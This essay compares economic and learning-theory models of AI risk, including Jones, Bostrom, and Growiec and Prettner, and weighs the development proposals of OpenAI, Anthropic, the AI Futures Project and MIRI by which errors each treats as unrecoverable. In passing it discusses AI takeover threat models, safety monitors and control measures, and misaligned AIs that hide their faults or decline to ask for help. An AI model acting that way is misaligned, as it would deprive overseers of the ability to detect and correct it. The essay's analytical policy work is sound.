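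### Learning by waiting and learning by using

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) model an economy in which many industries can switch to a new technology that makes them more productive but might do serious damage. People learn about the risks over time. In the model, the best policy is to adopt the technology slowly at first and faster later.

The most surprising result in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* is that people should sometimes adopt a faster-improving technology more slowly. In the published version, this happens if the damage would be large and proportional to the technology's productivity. A more productive technology would then also be more destructive, so people would gain more from learning about it before adopting it widely. Unregulated companies adopt it at the wrong rate because they don't pay for all the damage. A single rule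 for every industry helps but usually isn't enough to correct this.

Anyone who recommends delay on these grounds has to explain where the information will come from. In a paper on how quickly society should adopt AI, Gans (2024) considers the case where regulators learn about harms mainly by watching people use it. They then learn very little by waiting, and faster adoption can be better because it reveals the harms sooner. The argument is stronger if people can reverse adoption once they see a problem. Gans also points out that caution has drawbacks, citing a study in which patents on medical implants fell by 35% after it appeared that product liability law might be extended.

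In the water example, if no study is coming, the government could try the AI on a tenth of the country. It would gain £1 billion in the first year and risk only a tenth of the damage, so the trial would be worth 1 + 72 − 4 = £69 billion, compared with £42 billion for starting everywhere. But if a fault in the trial region would spread to the whole network, the trial would be worth only 1 + 72 − 40 = £33 billion, because the government would give up most of the first year's benefit without limiting the harm.

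Gans recommends trials of this kind in *The right way to regulate AI*, a commentary in the Oman Observer, so that people can find harms early enough to limit the damage. He also wants ways to make AI adoption more reversible. This approach seems right for chatbots and most business software. It is much less helpful for an AI that might take over, because a small trial could have the same result as a large one.

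### Learning theory without recoverable errors

Computer scientists study a more exact version of this problem in learning programs. They often judge a program by its *regret*, the total reward it misses compared with a standard such as the best possible strategy. A good program's regret grows more slowly than time, so its average regret per step shrinks towards zero.

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, point out that nearly all the theory assumes that a program can make up for any error later, and can therefore try everything. But a self-driving car can't make up for a fatal crash by driving well afterwards.

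A problem called "Heaven or Hell" illustrates the difficulty. A program has two possible actions. One leads to high reward for ever and the other to low reward for ever, and the program has no way to tell which is which. No program, however clever, can guarantee a good result here.

Theorists have mostly avoided the problem of unrecoverable errors by letting the program restart from time to time, or by assuming that it can always return to its earlier state. Some judge the program only against what was still possible after its own mistakes. By that standard, a program trapped in a permanently bad state counts as performing perfectly, since nothing it does there makes any difference.

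Plaut and colleagues instead give the program a mentor, who shows it what to do in its current situation whenever it asks. They also assume that what it learns in one situation applies to others, though less reliably the less similar they are. The program mostly acts by itself but asks for help when a situation is unfamiliar. They prove that both its average shortfall relative to the mentor and the share of steps on which it asks for help then shrink towards zero. Earlier proofs of this kind needed a limited number of possible situations, so that the program could eventually ask about every one.

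A program can therefore learn to do well in a world with some unrecoverable errors, without starting again. But the guarantee becomes very weak when situations differ in many ways. If they differ along *n* dimensions, the upper limit on regret after *T* steps grows roughly as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). To halve the average shortfall per step that this limit allows, a program needs 16 times as many steps with one dimension, and about 4 million times as many with ten.

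The mentor also has to know which actions are safe. A surgeon supervising an AI surgeon usually does, but nobody has experience supervising an AI that could take over. The proof assumes that some lessons carry over from weaker systems to stronger ones, so it doesn't establish how well they do. It also assumes that the program will ask for help when it should, but a misaligned AI might choose not to.

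### Growth against extinction

Some economists have tried to calculate how much risk of extinction people should accept in return for becoming richer. In the simplest model in *The A.I. Dilemma* by Charles Jones (2024), AI raises consumption by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. People can stop using it at any time and keep what they have gained, and Jones calculates when they should stop.

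How much risk is acceptable depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value to people. Economists describe this with a coefficient of risk aversion. A coefficient of 1, known as log utility, means that each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to welfare, however rich people already are. *What point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise*, an article from Stanford's economic policy institute (SIEPR), reports that people with log utility would accept a one-in-three chance of extinction for a 50-fold increase in consumption.

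We can reconstruct this result in a few steps. One more year of AI adds 10% to consumption and brings a 1% chance of losing everything. People should therefore stop when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, since 10% divided by 1% is ten. Suppose the ratio is about six today. With log utility, it rises by one each time consumption grows about 2.7-fold, so it reaches ten when consumption is about 55 times as high. At 10% growth a year this takes 40 years, and the chance of surviving that long is 0.99^40, or 67%.

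With a coefficient of 2, people would stop after only about four and a half years. Consumption would be 57% higher, and they would have run a total risk of about 4%. Extra consumption loses its value so quickly that no amount of it can raise welfare above a fixed ceiling. Jones finds that people with such preferences remain cautious even if AI leads to a singularity, in which growth speeds up without limit. They would accept considerably more risk if AI also cured diseases, because extra years of life don't lose their value as extra consumption does.

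Jones says he isn't trying to give an exact answer, because nobody can measure the inputs precisely. Mistakes are also easy to make in work like this. Houlden (2024) extended "The AI Dilemma" for the Effective Altruism Forum and later had to correct the results on whether to pause AI. The original code had found answers that were better than similar ones rather than the best overall. After the correction, a pause was the best choice in some cases.

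### Risk that arrives late

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, add the possibility that an AI takeover goes well at first and kills people later. They consider transformative AI, which could do every economically valuable task better than people, and split the chance of disaster into four parts:

p(doom) = *p*₁*p*₂*p*₃ + *p*₁*p*₂(1 − *p*₃)*p*₄

Here *p*₁ is the chance that transformative AI arrives, *p*₂ the chance that it then takes over the important decisions, and *p*₃ the chance that it is misaligned from the start. *p*₄ is the chance that an AI with good aims can't correct them when circumstances change. For example, it might continue some form of production after people discover that the pollution is deadly. If all four are 50%, the total risk is 19%.

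They then ask when an ideal planner acting for humanity would build such an AI. In their main case, AI raises growth from 1.75% to 30% a year, the planner's coefficient of risk aversion is 1.5, and welfare counts for 3% less for each year it lies in the future. The planner would go ahead only if the chance of immediate extinction was below 0.28%. With log utility, the limit is about 45%.

The planner tolerates more risk when disaster would come later. It would accept a 1.2% chance that the AI can't correct its aims and kills everyone after 50 years, because at a 3% discount rate everything beyond that point makes up only about 22% of total value. It would accept even certain extinction if that came at least 196 years after the takeover. But if the danger kept rising along with consumption, the planner would never build the AI.

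The 0.28% limit is less reliable than its two decimal places suggest. In this model, the tolerable risk of immediate extinction equals the share of total welfare that people would lose by doing without the AI. A limit of 0.28% means that ordinary growth already provides 99.7% of the welfare of the best possible AI future. The model gets this result by treating today's consumption as about 47,000 times the minimum people need to survive, a ratio we can work out from the published results. The ratio appears to come from measuring an average person's yearly spending in dollars and setting the cost of survival at one dollar a year. If the ratio were 100, the same formula would give a limit of about 6%.

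Growiec and Prettner write that a more patient population would accept a higher risk of immediate extinction in return for a long and prosperous future. Their figures support this for log utility, but not for their main case, where cutting the discount rate from 3% to 0.2% lowers the highest acceptable risk from 0.28% to 0.08%. When welfare has a ceiling, slow growth eventually brings people close to it too, so patient people have little reason to risk extinction for faster growth.

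The strongest conclusion is that the world spends far too little on making AI safe. Even with log utility, the planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction. With 30% growth, the remaining eighth would exceed today's consumption within about seven years, so this is less extreme than it sounds. The calculation assumes that money can remove the risk entirely, but these figures are so far above actual spending that the conclusion would hold even with quite large changes to the model.

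### Counting the people who die while others wait

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, looks at the question from the point of view of people already alive, about 170,000 of whom die every day. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an illness that would otherwise be fatal.

In his simplest calculation, people have 40 years left to live on average. A successful superintelligence would cure ageing and keep everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that it kills everyone immediately, launching it increases life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any *x* below about 97%.

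Few people would want to launch at such a risk if they could reduce it by waiting, so Bostrom also works out how long they should wait. About 2.5% of people die each year in his model, while safety research steadily reduces the danger of a launch. If *r* is the rate at which that danger falls, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, his formula implies that people should launch once the danger has dropped to:

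(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*)

For example, if the danger starts at 50% and falls by a fifth each year, the best time to launch is after about seven years, when the danger is just under 10%. After that, another year of research would save fewer lives than would be lost to ordinary causes during that year. If the danger falls by only 5% a year, people should wait nearly nine years and then accept a risk of 32%, because further delay would reduce the danger so little.

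Bostrom finds that people should usually wait longer if they discount the future or dislike risk, and less if life after superintelligence would be much better as well as longer. He expects safety research to go fastest once developers have the real system to study. When his model includes this, the best plan is often to develop the system quickly and then pause for a few months or years before using it widely. But this assumes developers can study the system safely, and merely running it could be the first critical try.

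A bigger difficulty is what Bostrom counts as a loss. He notes that the danger in his model could equally be read as the expected share of the population that a launch kills. By this count, a 97% chance of killing everyone is no worse than certainly killing 97% of people. That leaves out the finality of extinction, which mattered most to Parfit.

Suppose instead that people want above all to avoid extinction, and that humanity has a 0.1% chance each year of dying out from causes that superintelligence would remove. With *m*₀ at 0.1% instead of 2.5%, and *m*₁ at zero, the same formula gives a wait of about 21 years and a launch risk of about 0.4%. The AI is as dangerous as before and safety research is as fast, so the result differs only because the loss treated as unrecoverable is now humanity's extinction rather than each person's death.

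Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, weighed the danger of launching AGI against other threats to humanity, and was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be worth taking. Binder warned that people who care mainly about their own survival would accept more risk than is good for humanity. Better safety techniques might not protect everyone else, because such people could use them as a reason to launch sooner.

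In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström reads Bostrom's paper as an argument for rushing and finds that position "abhorrent". Another critic worried that people would quote the paper's surgery comparison and ignore its qualifications. Bostrom replied in the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that he would not endorse this point of view all things considered, but thought it could be part of a more plausible one.

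### Which inputs anyone has measured

Some of the numbers in these models are well supported. Governments record deaths, so Bostrom's 40 years and the annual death rate of 0.05% to 0.08% for healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries are fair approximations. Economists have measured past economic growth and estimated risk aversion from people's everyday choices, although the risk-aversion estimates span the range in which the models' answers change most.

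It is much less clear that those estimates apply to extinction. Someone who takes a dangerous job knows that other people will carry on if it kills them. Growiec and Prettner think people may be more willing to risk their own lives than to risk everyone's, and they describe using the standard method for extinction as "uncharted territory". They add that a few politicians and company leaders will probably make the decision, and that these people may be much less averse to risk than most people.

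The remaining inputs are guesses. Nobody has measured how likely a transformative AI is to be misaligned, and Growiec and Prettner chose their values for *p*₁ to *p*₄ to match well-known people's overall estimates. Their 30% growth rate assumes that the whole economy could grow as fast as computing power has. Nobody knows how quickly research reduces the risk of a takeover either. Chen and colleagues measured how much automated agents could reduce ten known faults, but a developer can't convert that into a yearly fall in the chance of extinction.

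The share of failures that are unrecoverable has the largest effect on the release calculation, and records of past failures can only put an upper limit on it. If people had seen 100 serious AI failures and recovered from all of them, they could be about 95% confident that the share was below 3%. Over 20 releases with a 5% chance of failure each, the total risk of an unrecoverable failure would then be below about 3%. But this limit would apply only to failures like those on record, and none of those came from a system able to take over.

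## Five proposals and the errors each treats as final

Nobody knows what share of serious AI failures would be unrecoverable, but anyone who proposes how to develop AI has to rely on a guess. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to recover from nearly every failure, while MIRI thinks building superintelligence with anything like current methods would itself be an unrecoverable error. OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI Futures Project fall in between.

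### Resilience to most failures

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor advise governments to get better at coping with many kinds of failure instead of focusing on preventing one. They suggest requiring developers to report accidents, protecting whistleblowers, hiring officials who understand AI, and helping defenders such as software companies use AI. Most of these measures would still be useful if AI turned out to be more dangerous than Narayanan and Kapoor expect.

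They call an AI takeover a speculative risk, meaning that nobody knows whether its true probability is above zero, and they would rather gather evidence than take drastic action against it. They also think drastic prevention would itself do damage. If governments let only a few licensed companies build powerful AI, those companies would gain a great deal of power, and a fault in one model could affect everyone who relied on it.

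The essay sets no point at which development should stop. Narayanan and Kapoor came closer to setting one in November 2025, when they published a list of points of agreement with members of the AI Futures Project. They accepted that a strong form of AGI, if it arrived soon, would not be a normal technology. They also agreed that a secret intelligence explosion, in which AIs rapidly improve their successors out of public view, would be bad, and that governments should watch for one.

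People mostly become resilient by surviving failures, so they can't practise for one that nobody would survive. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that companies and governments adopt AI slowly, so dangers have time to show up while people can still respond. That is reasonable for harms that spread as businesses adopt AI, but less convincing for an intelligence explosion inside one company, which outsiders might not see. Christiano's account of the METR researchers at Anthropic suggests that even visitors with access may be unable to publish what they learn.

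### Safety cases before training continues

OpenAI still relies on iterative deployment, but learning from released products could not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which happened during testing. On 28 September, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI called for developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. Ideally these would amount to a safety case, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Under this proposal, the developer would have to show that a run is safe before continuing it.

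OpenAI wants such a case to cover how training discourages misbehaviour, how the developer contains the model and how monitors would catch it if it misbehaved anyway. Some of the details respond directly to the events of July. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers should store agents' transcripts where nobody can alter them and track whether models recognise that they are being tested.

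In *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, 卜 explains how a run could be stopped. Someone from another team writes a dissent that looks for flaws in the safety case. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run. If staff don't respond to a high-priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically. If someone finds a new flaw that undermines the case, OpenAI starts a prepared plan to pause every run that depends on that case. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning. But according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), by November the company also required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and another before release.

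OpenAI treats the loss of human control over the future as the final error. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, promises that OpenAI will slow or stop work on systems it can't sufficiently safeguard. He adds that nobody should pursue fully autonomous self-improvement, in which AIs build their successors without people, until they can do so safely. On 30 November, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went further in *People must remain in control of the future*, arguing for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Their reason, quoted in the Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*, is that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding.

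David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches before he resigned, doubts that trial and error can work for autonomous agents at all. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* reports that he wants AI companies to have backup systems like those of nuclear power plants and busy airports. Safety cases are a step towards this, but Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thinks even the full set of guidelines would not be a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He worries, among other things, that developers would build the case by listing risks, which leaves out any that nobody has thought of.

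OpenAI largely concedes this. It calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power will be difficult, because each new level of ability brings new complexity. Its answer is to use several layers of protection, so that one may catch what another misses. That makes sense for errors people can survive, but Yudkowsky warns against relying on an argument with unknown gaps before a first critical try.

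A veto also depends on the judgment of the people who hold it. Frenkel, Volz and Freedman report in *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* that, months before the July attack, two OpenAI employees warned top executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing, and that the executives ignored them. Mowshowitz would extend the veto to the board and technical staff so that no single level of management holds it alone.

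### Anthropic's constitution and the dropped pledge

Claude's constitution, which Anthropic published in January 2026 to describe how its models should behave, states that humanity doesn't need to get everything about the transition to powerful AI right but does need to avoid irrecoverable mistakes. It lists among the worst outcomes a global takeover, either by AIs or by a group of people using them, and explicitly counts Anthropic as a possible such group. Anthropic therefore asks Claude not to undermine people's ability to correct, retrain or shut down AI systems, and describes this as insurance against flaws in how it trains Claude.

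Anthropic has been less consistent about when it would pause development. In its original Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023, it promised to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. It dropped that promise from the version that took effect in February 2026, and no longer commits to pausing when it lacks a significant lead over its competitors. It reasoned that the world could end up less safe if one careful developer stopped while others carried on.

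Suppose five companies each have an independent 2% chance of causing a permanent loss. The total risk is about 9.6%, and if one company stops, it falls only to about 7.8%. So a single company can't do much about an error that would be final for everyone. But a company that continues still adds almost two percentage points of risk, and Anthropic has to believe that its influence on the others makes up for this.

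In September, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that everyone should slow AI progress enough for safety work to keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the risk of disaster depends on how developers build AI and how societies govern it, rather than being fixed like the odds of a dice roll. He wants Congress to pass a law with five main elements: risk assessments that cover training and internal use, compulsory testing, outside evaluators with the same access as employees, a speed limit on self-improvement, and a rule that ties AI progress to progress in safety. Under the last rule, the government could block the training or use of a model that passed certain levels of ability without a matching improvement in safeguards, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

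The speed limit would make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to improve later ones. Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait. A 14-day wait would have ended about when OpenAI noticed its agents' message board in May, while a 60-day wait would also have covered the company's first attempt at a repair.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) describes an earlier, narrower draft bill from Anthropic. The bill would have let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Humanity could recover from many disasters of that size. But a hidden fault in an AI able to take over might not look foreseeable or imminent to anyone, so the government could have stopped many recoverable errors and still missed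 the unrecoverable one.

Amodei opposes stopping AI development altogether. In a passage quoted by Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), he calls stopping "both infeasible and undesirable", because he believes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that developers can build it safely. If Anthropic ever came to believe otherwise, he writes, "we would stop." But Anthropic would make that judgment itself, and it has already dropped one promise to pause. It will also judge whether to extend its current delay in training its next model. The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) says Anthropic will do so if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

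Amodei replies that people should not have to trust companies on this. He argues that one company going back on its voluntary commitments is enough to put the public at risk, which is roughly what critics feared in February. His remedy therefore depends on Congress. President Trump has argued that the danger of China catching up justifies lighter rules, and Amodei answers that stricter export controls would protect the American lead and give companies time to be careful. A law may become more likely in January, when Democrats take control of both houses, though Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, thinks the White House may still resist.

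### Plan A: a slower path with a way back

The AI Futures Project would have the United States and China slow AI development together. In its scenario *AI 2040: Plan A* (2026), the two countries agree to forbid runaway self-improvement and check that neither is cheating, so that superintelligence arrives in about 2040. Kokotajlo, who explains the plan in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, most wants to avoid two errors: losing control of AI and letting a few companies or leaders gain overwhelming power.

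He doubts that developers can keep repairing faults as they find them, because a capable misaligned AI might hide its faults. Under Plan A, countries would pause AI development in the mid-2030s, when AIs outperform top human experts, and set huge numbers of these AIs to work on alignment. The pause could continue indefinitely if alignment remained unsolved.

Kokotajlo's idea of reversibility is mostly about computing power. If the agreement collapsed after ten years, both countries would have far more computing power than when they signed it, perhaps 10 or 100 times as much, so a new race would be faster than the one they had avoided. If the last stretch to superintelligence would have taken a year before the deal, and speed rises in proportion to computing power, then ten times as much computing power would cut it to about five weeks. That might not be long enough to find and fix even one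 serious fault.

Plan A's solution is to give each side a way to disable or destroy the other's new data centres. Each could hold a switch that shuts down its rival's data centres, or both could build theirs abroad (for example, American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada), where destroying them would be less likely to start a war.

Even if the computers were destroyed, people would keep what they had learned from using them. Plan A also requires companies to publish their training methods and lets others catch up, so after a collapse many more developers would know how to build highly capable AI. Nobody could take those methods back, just as nobody can take back published weights. Kokotajlo admits that some of the progress might be irreversible. But he thinks how fast AI progresses depends heavily on computing power, so losing the new data centres should still slow a race down,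 and developers would also keep the published safety research.

The plan leaves most economic and social change to trial and error. By 2036–37 in the scenario, only 8% of Americans have jobs, and a citizens' dividend replaces lost income. Kulveit and colleagues might class this dependence on the state as unrecoverable. Kokotajlo sees the same danger and hopes to limit it by spreading AI across many companies and countries. That would prevent a monopoly, but it would not prevent the competition that Kulveit and colleagues blame for making people dispensable.

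Kokotajlo's team gives Plan A, or something like it, a 5–20% chance of happening, and he puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if it does. He defends it as better than the alternatives but thinks it would need constant attention. In the version of the interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), he compares it to the Soviet-American alliance in the Second World War, when officials who did not trust each other stayed in continuous contact, rather than to a treaty that leaders sign before going home. Officials in continuous contact would have a better chance of correcting the plan's mistakes.

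### MIRI's international halt

MIRI wants countries to stop much sooner. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Aaron Scher and colleagues at MIRI, proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would ban training runs of more than 10^24 operations, about a twentieth of what Epoch AI estimates was used to train GPT-4. Members would monitor any chip cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s and forbid research that brings superintelligence closer.

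MIRI most wants to prevent people from building superintelligence before anyone knows how to make it safe. Under its proposed halt, people could keep using existing AI and correcting its faults as usual. Unlike the other four proposals, which need a rule for stopping, MIRI's needs a rule for starting again. Scher and colleagues would keep the halt until development can continue without catastrophic risk, and Yudkowsky would want a design that should work for well-understood reasons. Neither condition has a date or a test for whether developers have met it.

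Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their agreement doesn't yet exist, and that better training methods could weaken it by letting developers build AI with dangerous abilities using less computing power. The closest proposal in Congress is a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that, according to Common Dreams, would permanently outlaw superintelligent AI. Unlike MIRI's proposal, it would be a national law, and its basic aim doesn't provide for restarting development.

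### Could people lift a halt?

A halt might be an unrecoverable error too. Bostrom counts permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe. An essay in Persuasion, replying to a different call for a treaty against superintelligence, argues that holding AI back could deprive people of tools they need to survive. Its main example is a new virus, since the same AI that could help design one might also help develop a vaccine against it.

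The people who enforce a halt might also refuse to end it. They would need the power to inspect data centres and restrict research around the world, and any government exempt from the rules would gain an advantage it might not want to give up. Or the halt might fail in a way that rules out a second attempt. The United States banned alcohol nationally in 1920, repealed the ban in 1933 and has never tried again. After a failed AI halt, governments might find it just as hard to win support for another, and secret projects might already be ahead.

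The usual reply is that people can lift a halt but can't undo a takeover. The record of past bans mostly supports the first claim. In 1974 biologists suspended some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and in February 1975, at a meeting in Asilomar, California, they agreed to resume most of them with safeguards. Lifting a ban can take decades, though, even in a democracy. The United States banned civilian supersonic flight over land in 1973, and no president ordered regulators to repeal the ban until 2025.

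How long a halt lasts depends on whether people keep the power to end it. If they have a 5% chance of lifting it each year, the chance that it is still in force after a century is less than 1%. But if the yearly chance starts at 5% and shrinks by a tenth every year, as researchers leave the field and the inspectors become more powerful, the chance that nobody ever lifts the halt is about 60%.

So a halt is recoverable if its designers take care to keep it that way. They could protect alignment research, keep existing AI in use, and make the halt expire unless governments vote to renew it. But an expiry date also gives impatient governments a regular opportunity to leave, and a halt that collapses early might be worse than none if computing power has built up in the meantime. Combining the halt with Plan A's limits on new data centres would help.

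People might also take a long time to notice that a halt was a mistake, since they wouldn't see the cures it had prevented. Many would die in the meantime, but the error would still be recoverable as long as someone could lift the halt. This is a good argument for choosing a halt over a launch that might be fatal, if the risk of a takeover is substantial and the halt can be lifted.

| Proposal | Errors treated as final | Left to trial and error | What would stop development | Main objection | Reply |
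| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Narayanan and Kapoor: resilience | Very few | Nearly all AI failures | No fixed point, but governments should watch for a secret intelligence explosion | People can't practise for a failure they wouldn't survive | AI spreads slowly enough for people to respond, and drastic prevention does its own damage |
| OpenAI: iterative deployment with safety cases | Loss of human control, even to an aligned AI | Faults that appear in monitored training and use | A veto, an unanswered alert or a safety case that no longer holds | A list of known risks leaves out unknown ones | Several layers of protection may catch what one misses |
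| Anthropic: pacing the frontier | Takeover by AIs or by a small group of people | Most other mistakes | Abilities that outrun safeguards, or a loss of belief that AI can be safe | Anthropic judges itself and has already dropped a promise to pause | Outside evaluators and a law should decide |
| AI Futures Project: Plan A | Loss of control and extreme concentration of power | Most economic and social change | Reaching expert-level AI with alignment unsolved | Knowledge remains after the computers are gone | Less computing power would still slow a new race |
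| MIRI: international halt | Building superintelligence before anyone can make it safe | Existing AI | Development stops at once and restarts only when it is safe | The halt could become permanent, or fail and rule out another | People can usually lift a halt but can't undo a takeover |
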